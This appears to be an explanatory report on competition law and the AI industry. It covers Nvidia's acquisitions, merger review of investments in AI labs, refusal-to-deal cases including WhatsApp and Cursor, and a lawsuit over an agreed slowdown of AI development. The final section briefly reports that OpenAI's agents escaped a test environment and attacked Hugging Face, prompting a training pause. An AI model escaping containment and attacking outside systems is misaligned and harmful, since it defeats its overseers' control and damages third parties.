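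The FTC had to show that Nvidia would be able to harm its rivals and would gain from it. On the first point, the FTC concluded that most rivals could not realistically switch to x86 or MIPS, two other design families. Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm's *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021) cited RISC-V, a design that anyone can use without paying royalties. Nvidia's own SmartNIC already used RISC-V for one of its core processors. This supports their argument, though replacing one core is easier than replacing Arm throughout a product. The companies also argued that Arm's existing contracts ruled out the conduct the FTC feared. But a rival planning a new chip might need a new licence, and an old contract would not necessarily protect it.

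### Would cutting off a rival pay?

The FTC alleged that Nvidia's profits on extra chip sales would probably exceed the profits from licensing Arm's designs neutrally. Invented numbers show how an economist might test this. A rival sells one million chips a year, and Arm earns $2 on each. Nvidia earns $50 on each competing chip it sells. If Nvidia buys Arm and refuses the rival a licence, it loses $2 million in licensing profit. It gets that money back if 40,000 of the rival's customers buy a chip from Nvidia instead:

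break-even share of customers = licence profit per chip ÷ Nvidia's profit per chip = $2 ÷ $50 = 4%

If 10% of the customers switch to Nvidia, it gains $5 million and comes out $3 million ahead. The refusal is profitable even if the other 90% buy from Intel or anyone else. A company that licenses a cheap but necessary part of an expensive product usually has a low break-even point, which is why the FTC's allegation was plausible even without market share figures.

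Nvidia replied that this calculation ignored its main business, selling graphics processors (GPUs). These work alongside CPUs, so Nvidia said it wanted many companies making good CPUs at low prices. In the example, suppose Nvidia earns $5,000 on each GPU. If cutting off the rival raises CPU prices and Nvidia sells just 600 fewer GPUs as a result, the $3 million gain disappears. Nvidia could also lose royalties if other licensees became worried and moved to RISC-V. The argument is sound in principle, but it is strongest for data-centre CPUs and weaker for car processors, where Nvidia would have less reason to want its rivals to do well.

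Besides a refusal to license, the CMA considered partial foreclosure, through higher prices or worse designs for rivals. It found that Nvidia would have the ability and the incentive to foreclose makers of data-centre CPUs and SmartNICs. If slow technical support reduced the sales of the rival in the example by 100,000, Nvidia would lose $200,000 in royalties and would again need only 4% of those customers to switch to its own products to make up the loss. Slow support is also much harder to prove than a refusal to license.

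### Rivals' secrets and Nvidia's promises

Arm's licensees shared confidential information with Arm when they needed help designing, testing or debugging a chip. The FTC alleged that Nvidia could use this information to adjust its own plans if it bought Arm. Licensees might then share less with Arm, which would make their products worse even if Nvidia never looked at the information. The FTC also expected Arm to stop pursuing inventions that would help Nvidia's competitors.

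Nvidia offered to have a separate entity, the Arm Licensing Company, handle licensing outside China. This company would offer every customer non-discriminatory terms and the same technical support as before. Firewalls would keep licensees' secrets from Nvidia, and rivals would receive new designs at substantially the same time as Nvidia's own engineers. These promises addressed the complaints about access and secrecy fairly directly. They did less about the direction of research, because timely access to Arm's designs would not help a rival if Arm never developed the design it needed. Someone would also have had to monitor the firewalls for years.

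No judge ever weighed the promises against the risks, because Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022, before the FTC's administrative trial due that August. The FTC had not needed to ask a federal court to halt the deal in the meantime, since foreign reviews were already holding it up. It described Nvidia's withdrawal as the first abandonment of a litigated vertical merger in many years. SoftBank then announced a public share offering for Arm, with forecasts of record revenue and profit that make it harder to believe Arm needed Nvidia's money as badly as the companies had claimed. The complaint remains useful as a statement of the theory, but it lacks the authority of a court decision.

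### Run:ai and the deals that fall below the thresholds

Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps data centres use AI chips more efficiently, led to a dispute over which authorities could review it. Run:ai's revenue was too low for the deal to meet the review thresholds in Italy or at EU level. But Italy's competition authority used its power to "call in" smaller deals that it thinks may pose concrete risks to competition, and then referred this one to the European Commission, which accepted the referral on 31 October 2024. In December the Commission concluded that the purchase raised no competition concerns and cleared it, as EU Reporter recorded.

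Nvidia sued the Commission anyway, in the EU's General Court (case T-15/25). It relied on the Court of Justice's September 2024 ruling on Illumina, a gene-sequencing company that had bought a developer of cancer tests. The court held that the Commission cannot accept a referral from a country that lacks the power to review the deal itself. Italy had such a power, but Nvidia called it loosely defined and discretionary, according to CNA's *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai*. Weil's *Catch me if you can* points out that the Illumina judgment did not expressly consider call-in powers like Italy's, so it does not settle the case.

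At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). The case was still pending in June, when Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, warned that a win for Nvidia would leave several national authorities reviewing the same deal at different times. Nine EU countries had call-in powers and 12 more were due to get them (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). Gray added that nearly all of the nine except Italy had called in only one merger. The outcome matters for AI because the ordinary thresholds are mostly based on revenue, and a start-up can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars before it has much revenue.

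### Groq and Hugging Face

In December 2025 Nvidia made a deal with Groq, an AI chip start-up. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* calls it a $20 billion purchase and says that Groq's chief executive and other key staff moved to Nvidia. Reuters, as relayed by Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, describes an agreement to license Groq's technology and hire its engineers. The second description is probably more precise. The difference matters legally because a licence combined with job offers may not need merger clearance. The Justice Department has examined the deal, along with Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers.

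Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to investors and up to $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nvidia said Hugging Face had more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models.

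Like Arm, Hugging Face serves companies on every side of the chip business. According to NDTV, officials want to know whether Nvidia would gain control of one of the main channels through which AI reaches developers. Nvidia could, for example, make models easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's, or delay updates that AMD's customers need. It might also learn competitors' plans. UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face* notes that Hugging Face sells tools to organisations that work with closed AI systems, including chip makers.

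The incentive test is easy to satisfy. Developers can download most models from Hugging Face without paying, so Nvidia would give up almost no licensing profit by serving a competitor's customers badly. It would mainly risk driving users away from a website it had just paid nearly $13 billion for. Ability is harder to prove, because a laboratory can put a copy of an open model on another website in an afternoon, while a chip maker that lost its Arm licence might need years to redesign its products. The government would have to show that developers would not follow the model to another site, perhaps because their software and habits are built around Hugging Face.

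Nvidia has said that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. Nvidia's more detailed promises about Arm did not satisfy the FTC, so the Justice Department would presumably want any commitment this time to be binding. As of late October 2026, the department's officials were still asking questions, and Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

A European court ruling in an unrelated case could help anyone challenging the deal in Europe. On 9 September 2026 the General Court upheld the Commission's decision to stop Booking from buying a flight-booking company. Booking had 60–70% of the market for hotel bookings through online travel agencies. Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli* explains that a merger can be unlawful if it "consolidates and perpetuates" weak competition, even if competition does not get measurably worse. Nvidia is likewise strong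 in one business and buying a route to customers in another. The Commission would still need jurisdiction, which may depend on the Run:ai case if Hugging Face's European revenue is too low.

### Material influence and the British partnership decisions

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have supplied OpenAI and Anthropic with money and compute without taking them over. The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, according to *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025). The CMA can review some such deals because British merger rules cover "material influence" as well as outright control.

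A company has material influence if it can significantly affect another's commercial policy without being able to dictate it. Shares, board seats or a contract the other company depends on can give it that influence. The two higher levels are de facto control, which is control in practice without a majority of the votes, and legal control. The CMA can review a deal that gives a company material influence for the first time or moves it up a level, as Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains. The deal must also pass a size test.

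| Deal | Decision | Could the CMA review it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes, and it cleared the deal | Microsoft had acquired a team and its know-how, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No | Anthropic's British revenue and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google had not acquired material influence |
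| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 and had not moved up to de facto control |

The CMA therefore considered the effect on competition in only one of the four cases, and in that case Microsoft had mainly hired people. The two Anthropic decisions rest on different grounds. Amazon's investment failed the size test because Anthropic's British revenue was no more than £70 million and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any relevant product or service. The CMA therefore did not have to decide how much influence Amazon had. In Google's case, it examined the relationship and found that Google had too little influence over Anthropic for the deal to count as a merger. A fast-growing laboratory can soon become large enough to meet the size test, but its growth does not necessarily give an investor more influence.

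The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) invited comments in December 2023, shortly after Microsoft helped bring Sam Altman back as OpenAI's chief executive. The CMA opened a formal inquiry only on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority closed investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI partnership*, the CMA looked at Microsoft's investment, its role in OpenAI's governance and its supply of compute. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a great deal of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

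Because Microsoft already had influence over OpenAI in 2019, more investment and a closer partnership would count as a new merger only if they gave Microsoft control. OpenAI was then a small research organisation that had not released ChatGPT. The rule lets an investor take a stake before a laboratory is important and avoid a later review as long as the investor's level of influence stays the same. This is a weakness in the British system when companies grow this fast.

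In January 2025, while the CMA was still investigating the partnership, the companies reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for compute, and the CMA took the change into account. OpenAI's need for more chips is enough to explain the change, but the long inquiry may have added some pressure. Joel Bamford, a CMA executive director, warned that the decision concerned only jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, as ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported.

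TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that some critics suspected the government's wish for economic growth had influenced the CMA. The timing gives some reason for that suspicion but doesn't prove it, and the CMA's reasoning follows from the statute. The CMA limited its decision to the partnership "in its current form". Microsoft's 27% stake came later, from OpenAI's reorganisation that October, so the CMA had not considered it.

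American law has no equivalent levels of control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act can apply to the purchase of any part of a company's shares, except for purely passive investments. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied it to du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors, which had helped du Pont sell paint and fabrics to the car maker. Du Pont had bought the shares about thirty years before the government sued, but the Court allowed the challenge because it judged the threat to competition at the time of the lawsuit. An American authority could challenge an old stake in an AI lab on the same reasoning, though it would have to prove likely harm to competition.

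### What the FTC found in the contracts

The FTC studied three of these partnerships. In January 2024 it used its research powers to order Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information. The orders did not accuse any company of a violation. FTC staff published the results in January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

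The staff found that the cloud companies had received equity and, in some cases, a share of the laboratories' revenue. They also had various rights to be consulted, control certain decisions or be an exclusive partner. The laboratories had promised to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The partners also shared technology and information, including some that outsiders could not get.

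The spending promises give a cloud company an advantage over other investors. Suppose it pays $4 billion for shares in a laboratory, which agrees to spend $3 billion of that on the investor's cloud. If the investor earns a 40% margin on this spending, which would otherwise have gone to another cloud, it makes $1.2 billion and has in effect paid $2.8 billion for the shares. A pension fund would pay the full $4 billion. The laboratory may benefit too, because the cloud company can afford to offer it better terms. But a rival cloud loses a $3 billion customer, possibly even if its service was cheaper.

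The FTC's staff raised concerns that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for a laboratory to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the laboratories. The last concern is similar to the one about Arm. Microsoft sells its own AI assistant and Google sells its own models, so each could benefit from knowing what a laboratory plans to release. The study is good evidence that such terms exist, but it covered only three partnerships and did not measure any effect on prices, quality or entry, so it cannot show how much harm the terms have done.

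### Hiring the staff and licensing the models

A company can obtain much of an AI laboratory's value without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid to license Inflection's models. Inflection continued under new management. Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that August.

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait before completing it. The rule covers purchases of shares, assets and certain other ownership interests. It does not cover hiring, and the agencies have generally treated a licence as a purchase of assets only if it is exclusive. A laboratory can therefore, without a filing, license its models to one company on a non-exclusive basis, pass the fee to its investors and let that company hire its engineers. The laboratory may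 still own its models afterwards but have no staff to build new ones.

Even without a filing, the agencies can investigate a deal and sue afterwards, although they would have to persuade a judge that a licence and a group of new employees amount to an acquisition of assets. A remedy would also be difficult, because a court can't order engineers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell shares.

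Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid a merger review. The department's questions about Groq, reported in October 2026, show that it remained interested in these arrangements. In March 2026 the two agencies also asked the public whether to change the exemptions for minority purchases and for shares bought "solely for investment", according to National Law Review's *Competition Currents* (2026). Changing these exemptions could bring more investments in laboratories to the agencies' attention, but it would not affect deals in which nobody buys shares unless the agencies also changed how they treat licences.

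The CMA took a more direct approach with Inflection, reasoning that a team of employees and their know-how can be a business even if their former employer survives. That is sensible, because a young laboratory's staff may be worth more than its equipment. The European Commission had also wanted to look at Inflection, but the countries that had requested a review withdrew their requests after the Illumina ruling.

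### Why laboratories make these deals

Training a frontier model takes more money than most start-ups can raise and more compute than most clouds can supply. Microsoft's early investment gave OpenAI a supercomputer several years before ChatGPT had paying customers. A cloud company can judge the technical risk better than most investors and can supply processors when cash alone would not buy them. If authorities had blocked the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Google's strongest competitors in AI might have been much weaker. This is a serious argument for tolerating minority stakes, and the rapid turnover among leading models supports it.

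Hiring deals can also help competition. A start-up that has run out of money may close without one, and its engineers should be free to work where they like. Investors may also be more willing to fund the next laboratory if they know they can recover some of their money if it fails. The CMA's view of Inflection as a weak competitor fits this account. Groq fits it less well, because a chip start-up whose technology Nvidia valued at billions of dollars may have been one of the few likely to challenge Nvidia.

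These arguments support giving laboratories money and compute, but they don't justify every term attached. The cost of building data centres for a laboratory can justify a temporary spending commitment, as it did for Microsoft. It is a much weaker reason to let an investor see the laboratory's unreleased products or stop it from buying extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft remains a major shareholder in OpenAI even though OpenAI has gained the right to use other clouds, so a laboratory can evidently keep its investor without accepting permanent exclusivity.

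## Refusing access: Google's ad tools, WhatsApp and AI models

A company can also harm a competitor by refusing to supply it. American law usually allows this, and European law allows it less often. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let competing chatbots back onto WhatsApp, which an American court would probably not have done. The same laws apply to AI laboratories when they decide who may use their models.

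### The American rule and its narrow exception

The best-known American case in which a monopolist lost for refusing to deal is *Aspen Skiing*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket and mostly split the revenue according to use. The larger company then offered Highlands a fixed 12.5%, less than it had been earning, and ended the ticket when Highlands declined. It also refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets, even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the local market fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. The Court upheld an award of damages because the larger company had turned away sales and annoyed its own customers without a good business reason, apparently to weaken a competitor.

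In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the limit of what section 2 of the Sherman Act covers. A telecommunications law required Verizon to open its network to competitors, and a customer of one competitor complained that Verizon had filled that competitor's orders badly. The Court rejected the antitrust claim. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so its reluctance did not suggest that it was giving up profits to hurt anyone, and a regulator was already supervising it. The Court also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment, turn judges into price setters and make it easier for competitors to collude.

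Lower courts have kept the exception narrow. In the Qualcomm case, the Ninth Circuit recognised a duty to deal only if a company ends a voluntary and profitable arrangement, sells the same product to similar customers, and has no conceivable purpose except to give up short-term gains for higher profits after excluding a competitor.

A 2013 case about Windows shows how hard that is to prove. Microsoft had let outside developers use certain features of a test version of Windows 95, then withdrew its support. Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, sued and lost in the Tenth Circuit. Withdrawing support might have made Windows less attractive, but it helped Microsoft sell Office, so Novell could not show that Microsoft as a whole had sacrificed any profit.

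### Two European tests

The EU's Court of Justice set a demanding test in *Bronner* (1998). An Austrian newspaper with 3.6% of daily circulation wanted to use the home-delivery network of a publisher with almost 47%. The Court held that refusing would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, had no objective justification, and concerned a service the newspaper could not do without. The newspaper could still use the post or kiosks, even if they were less convenient. It also had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a newspaper as large as its competitor, not just that it was too small to afford its own.

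The Court took a different approach in its February 2025 judgment on Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Google had not let the energy company Enel X connect an app for finding and booking charging stations. Drivers could still use the app on their phones, so Enel X would have struggled to meet the *Bronner* test. The Court held that the test did not apply because Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps as well as its own. Refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse if access would make the app more attractive to consumers and the refusal could harm competition. Google could justify a refusal by showing that access was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise it had to provide access within a reasonable time but could charge a fair fee.

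| | United States, after *Trinko* | EU, system built for the owner's own use (*Bronner*) | EU, system built for outsiders too (Android Auto) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the company that refuses | Monopoly power | Dominant position | Dominant position |
| Competitor's need for access | Need alone creates no duty | Access must be indispensable | Access need only make the product more attractive |
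| Earlier dealing | Usually necessary | Not necessary | Not necessary with this competitor |
| Sacrifice of short-term profit | Usually necessary | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| Effect on competition | Harm to competition | Likely end of all competition from the applicant | Possible harm to competition |

A laboratory that opens its models to outside developers therefore takes on more legal risk in the EU than one that keeps them for its own products. This added risk could discourage laboratories from opening their models, and a similar concern was part of the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Trinko*.

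### Google's advertising tools: a refusal or a tie?

A plaintiff can avoid the strict American rule by showing that the monopolist restricted its customers as well as its competitors. The government did so in its second case against Google. A website uses a publisher ad server to choose which advertisement to show, and an ad exchange to auction the space. Google owned the ad server DFP and the exchange AdX, and it gave websites AdX's real-time bids only if they used DFP.

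Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, ruled on 17 April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and had tied its two products together. She rejected a claim about advertiser ad networks because the government had not properly defined that market. Google argued that *Trinko* allowed it to refuse to connect its exchange to competing ad servers. According to Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), the judge answered that this policy coerced publishers, Google's own customers, into using its ad server, DFP. She also found that no regulator supervised this business as one had supervised Verizon in *Trinko*, and that Google had given up short-term benefits to weaken competitors, as the defendant had in *Aspen Skiing*.

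Calling the policy a tie made the case much easier to win, because a plaintiff who alleges tying does not have to prove earlier dealing or a sacrifice of profit. But a plaintiff could describe many refusals to connect two products as ties. A sensible limit is to count a refusal as a tie only if customers want the products separately and lose that choice. If a dominant laboratory supplied its best model only to businesses that also used its coding tool, those businesses could allege a tie. If it instead declined to supply one competing toolmaker, its other customers could still combine the model with any tool they liked, and *Trinko* would probably protect the refusal.

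### Why Google keeps its exchange

On 2 September 2026 Judge Brinkema refused to order Google to sell AdX, and the court unsealed her reasons two weeks later. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that, like Judge Mehta, she applied the *Microsoft* test of causation and found the government's evidence too weak to justify a break-up. Google also owed its position to advertisers attracted by its search engine, to acquisitions that regulators had cleared and to years of investment. The government had not named a viable buyer. AdX was deeply integrated with Google systems containing more than 100 million lines of code, and comparable migrations had taken five to eight years. She instead chose rules that Google could carry out within 15 months.

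The judge had found that Google acquired these monopolies illegally, whereas Judge Mehta had found only that it illegally maintained its search monopoly. She acknowledged that this difference strengthened the case for a sale, but still refused to order one. Anyone hoping to break up an AI company through a similar case will therefore need strong evidence that illegal conduct created its market position.

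Under her ruling, Google must end the tie and send AdX's real-time bids to competing ad servers on the same terms as DFP. It must also connect both products to Prebid, open-source software that publishers use to collect bids. Publishers will be able to move their data to another ad server and set different minimum prices for different exchanges. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that ending Google's uniform pricing rules alone would cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6% of ad spending. A monitor with access to Google's documents, employees and source code will check compliance for six years.

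The Department of Justice (2026) called this substantial relief. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues it changes very little for Google's monopolies. The estimated fee cut suggests publishers would notice a difference. But Google will still profit from favouring its own products, so the effect of the remedies depends largely on whether the monitor can detect subtle favouritism.

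None of these rules had taken effect by mid-November, when the parties were still working out the final judgment (Digiday, *Ad Tech Briefing*). In October, they had disagreed mainly about deadlines and who would monitor compliance (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight*). Google plans to appeal the liability ruling (The Indian Express, *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*). An appeals court may then decide whether the judge was right to treat Google's policy as a tie.

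### Meta's ban on chatbots in WhatsApp

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. AI companies used it to offer ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia inside WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced a ban on general-purpose AI assistants from other companies. When the ban took full effect on 15 January 2026, Meta AI was the only such assistant left on WhatsApp.

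Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban in Italy while it investigated. Brazil's authority, CADE, issued a similar order in January 2026. The Commission opened a case in December 2025 but left Italy out until April 2026 (PPC Land, *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, 2026). Rogers and Fila observe in *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* that the Commission has fallen behind several other authorities in using emergency orders.

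In March 2026 Meta readmitted the assistants for a fee. The Commission thought the fee was high enough to keep them out, as the ban had. In an invented example, an assistant that earns €1 and sends 100 messages per user each month would lose money on any fee above one cent a message, even if it had no other costs. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called Meta's fee economically unsustainable for competitors but gave no details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta also offered a free month in May, which did not satisfy the Commission.

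On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October. This was an interim measure, which requires the Commission to show an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. According to the provisional findings in the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appeared to have held a dominant position in consumer communication apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023, and to have abused it by refusing access to infrastructure that it had developed for others and previously opened to them.

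That description brings the case close to Android Auto. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that a company refusing access for the first time can generally defend itself on the ground that the access is not indispensable, while withdrawing existing access is easier to condemn. ChatGPT plainly does not need WhatsApp to survive. A small assistant that depends on WhatsApp to find users might, but the Commission does not have to prove this if the Android Auto test applies.

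Meta argued that competitors did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta could hardly argue that its systems were unable to cope with chatbots after readmitting them for a fee, although the extra traffic might still justify a fee that covered its cost. Meta's argument about price is stronger. It called the order overreach because some of the world's largest companies would get free use of a product that other European businesses pay for. Under the *Android Auto* judgment, a dominant company may charge a fair fee for access, so a final decision could permit one even if the ban was illegal.

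An American plaintiff would have had much more trouble. Meta had voluntarily given the assistants access to WhatsApp, but free of charge, so it would be hard to show that Meta gave up profitable sales. The plaintiff would also need to prove that Meta has monopoly power in American messaging, where WhatsApp faces strong competition from Apple's iMessage.

Meta said it would appeal the EU order. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law. Before this order, it had last imposed interim measures in 2019, on the chip maker Broadcom, and Ribera said it would use them again in similar circumstances.

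### OpenAI and Cursor

AI laboratories have begun to refuse access too. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several laboratories. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date. The title of its notice, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, linked the decision to the new owner. SpaceX also owns the business that develops Grok.

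The history helps Cursor because OpenAI had supplied it voluntarily and OpenAI's start-up fund was an early investor in Cursor's maker. OpenAI also sells access to the same models to many other developers at published prices, so a court could order it to resume sales without having to set a price itself. This removes one of the Supreme Court's objections to forced sharing.

Cursor would still have to show that OpenAI gave up profit. Suppose OpenAI earns $6 a month from each of 1,000 Cursor users through its API, and $20 a month from each subscriber to Codex, its own coding tool (these numbers are invented). Cutting off Cursor would cost OpenAI $6,000 a month. OpenAI would recover this if 300 of the users, or 30%, moved to Codex, by the same break-even calculation as in the Arm case.

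If 400 customers move, OpenAI immediately gains $2,000 a month and sacrifices nothing, as in the Novell case. If only 100 move, it loses $4,000 a month, and Cursor can argue that OpenAI is accepting a loss to weaken a competitor. The American test is therefore hardest to meet when a refusal takes the most customers from a competitor, which is a weakness in the test.

OpenAI also has a plausible business reason. Before the purchase, Cursor competed with Codex but was also a large customer. Now OpenAI would be helping a company that trains competing models and might use OpenAI's answers to improve them. OpenAI's terms already prohibit that use, so a European court might ask why OpenAI did not rely on them. An American court would probably accept that a supplier does not have to trust a promise from a competitor, especially one whose owner is suing it. Anthropic had made a similar decision in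 June 2025, when it sharply reduced direct access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI would buy it.

Alternative models are probably the greatest obstacle to a claim by Cursor against OpenAI. Programmers can choose Claude or Gemini inside Cursor, and Cursor's owner has Grok. Cursor would have to show that, despite these alternatives, OpenAI had monopoly power over coding models in the United States or a dominant position in the EU. If Cursor showed dominance in the EU, it could argue that the Android Auto test applied because OpenAI built its API for outside developers. In the United States, Cursor would probably lose even if OpenAI were a monopolist.

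### Restricting a model for safety

OpenAI has also limited the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to selected testers. The limit has an obvious safety reason, since a function that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break in as well as help a company repair them. But security companies without access may lose customers to those that have it. If OpenAI used the full functions in its own security product while denying them to competing firms, they would have reason to suspect that safety was an excuse.

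OpenAI would have a strong defence in an American court. If it never offered these functions to the public, there is no earlier arrangement to restore, and a credible safety reason means that exclusion is not the only conceivable purpose. EU law is stricter, because a dominant company must show that the restriction has an objective justification and goes no further than necessary. The Android Auto judgment recognises the security of a platform as a justification, but the Court did not have to consider danger to people outside the platform.

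In 1991 the EU's lower court rejected such a defence from Hilti, a maker of nail guns. Hilti had restricted cartridge sales when customers might use other companies' nails, which it said were unsafe. But it had never asked the British authorities to act against the nails, and the court said that a dominant company should not take it upon itself to eliminate products it considers dangerous. OpenAI's position is better because it is restricting its own product. Still, the case suggests that a laboratory that intends to rely on a danger in court should first report it to the responsible authorities.

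The American case against Kodak shows how internal records can expose a pretext. Kodak stopped selling spare parts to independent repair companies and later argued that it was protecting its patents. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 1997. Only 65 of the thousands of parts were patented, and a Kodak manager testified that he had not thought about patents when the policy began. *Trinko* has since made similar claims harder to bring, but such evidence would still be relevant if a laboratory's reason for refusing access were in dispute.

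For Astra, a court would therefore want the results of the cyber tests, the danger threshold that OpenAI had set beforehand and the minutes of the meeting at which it decided to restrict access. Documents written before any competitor complained would carry more weight than a report prepared for the lawsuit. The court would also compare the restriction with the danger, since withholding a function that writes working attacks is easier to justify than withholding the whole model. Finally, it would ask whether identity checks, logging or limits on use could have reduced the risk enough for OpenAI to give more companies access.

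To treat applicants even-handedly, OpenAI needs criteria they can read in advance, such as a record of legitimate security work, controls against theft of the model's output and a willingness to accept audits. The staff who apply these criteria should not also be responsible for selling OpenAI's competing products. Every rejected applicant should get a written reason and a chance of review, and OpenAI's own teams should meet equivalent security standards.

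Suppose 100 security companies meet the published criteria and 20 of them compete with OpenAI. OpenAI admits 60 of the 80 others, or 75%, but only five of the 20 competitors. At 75%, it would have admitted 15 competitors. The competitors may have weaker controls or may want riskier functions, so the gap does not prove a pretext. But OpenAI would have to use its records to explain why it did not admit the other ten.

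A laboratory may have both motives, since a real danger can also be a convenient reason to keep competitors out. In an American court, a commercial motive would not by itself make a well-founded restriction illegal. A court would be more suspicious if the restriction outlasted the danger, for example if competing models with the same functions were freely available and OpenAI still refused access only to its competitors. This assumes that OpenAI acted alone, because an agreement with other laboratories to hold back a model would fall under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

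## The lawsuit over an agreed slowdown of AI development

In September 2026, people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the development of AI. American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors much more strictly than a decision by one company, and it has no general exception for agreements meant to make a product safer. The four companies have a good defence for now, because they may not have agreed on any particular limit. They would face more legal risk if they carried out the plan their executives praised.

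### From the July statement to the lawsuit

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to KSL's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The same month, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website that Nvidia later agreed to buy. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training and slowed other work.

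In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each laboratory give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Laboratories in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on development, and governments would eventually extend the limits to authoritarian countries. In an example of such an agreement from the law firm Holland & Knight, if a model could exploit software flaws at a certain rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before training it further or releasing it. The limits could also cover training compute and the use of AI to improve AI.

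Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California, and asked to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to make slower progress than competition would have produced, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They accept that any of the companies may slow down on its own. They also don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic,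 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

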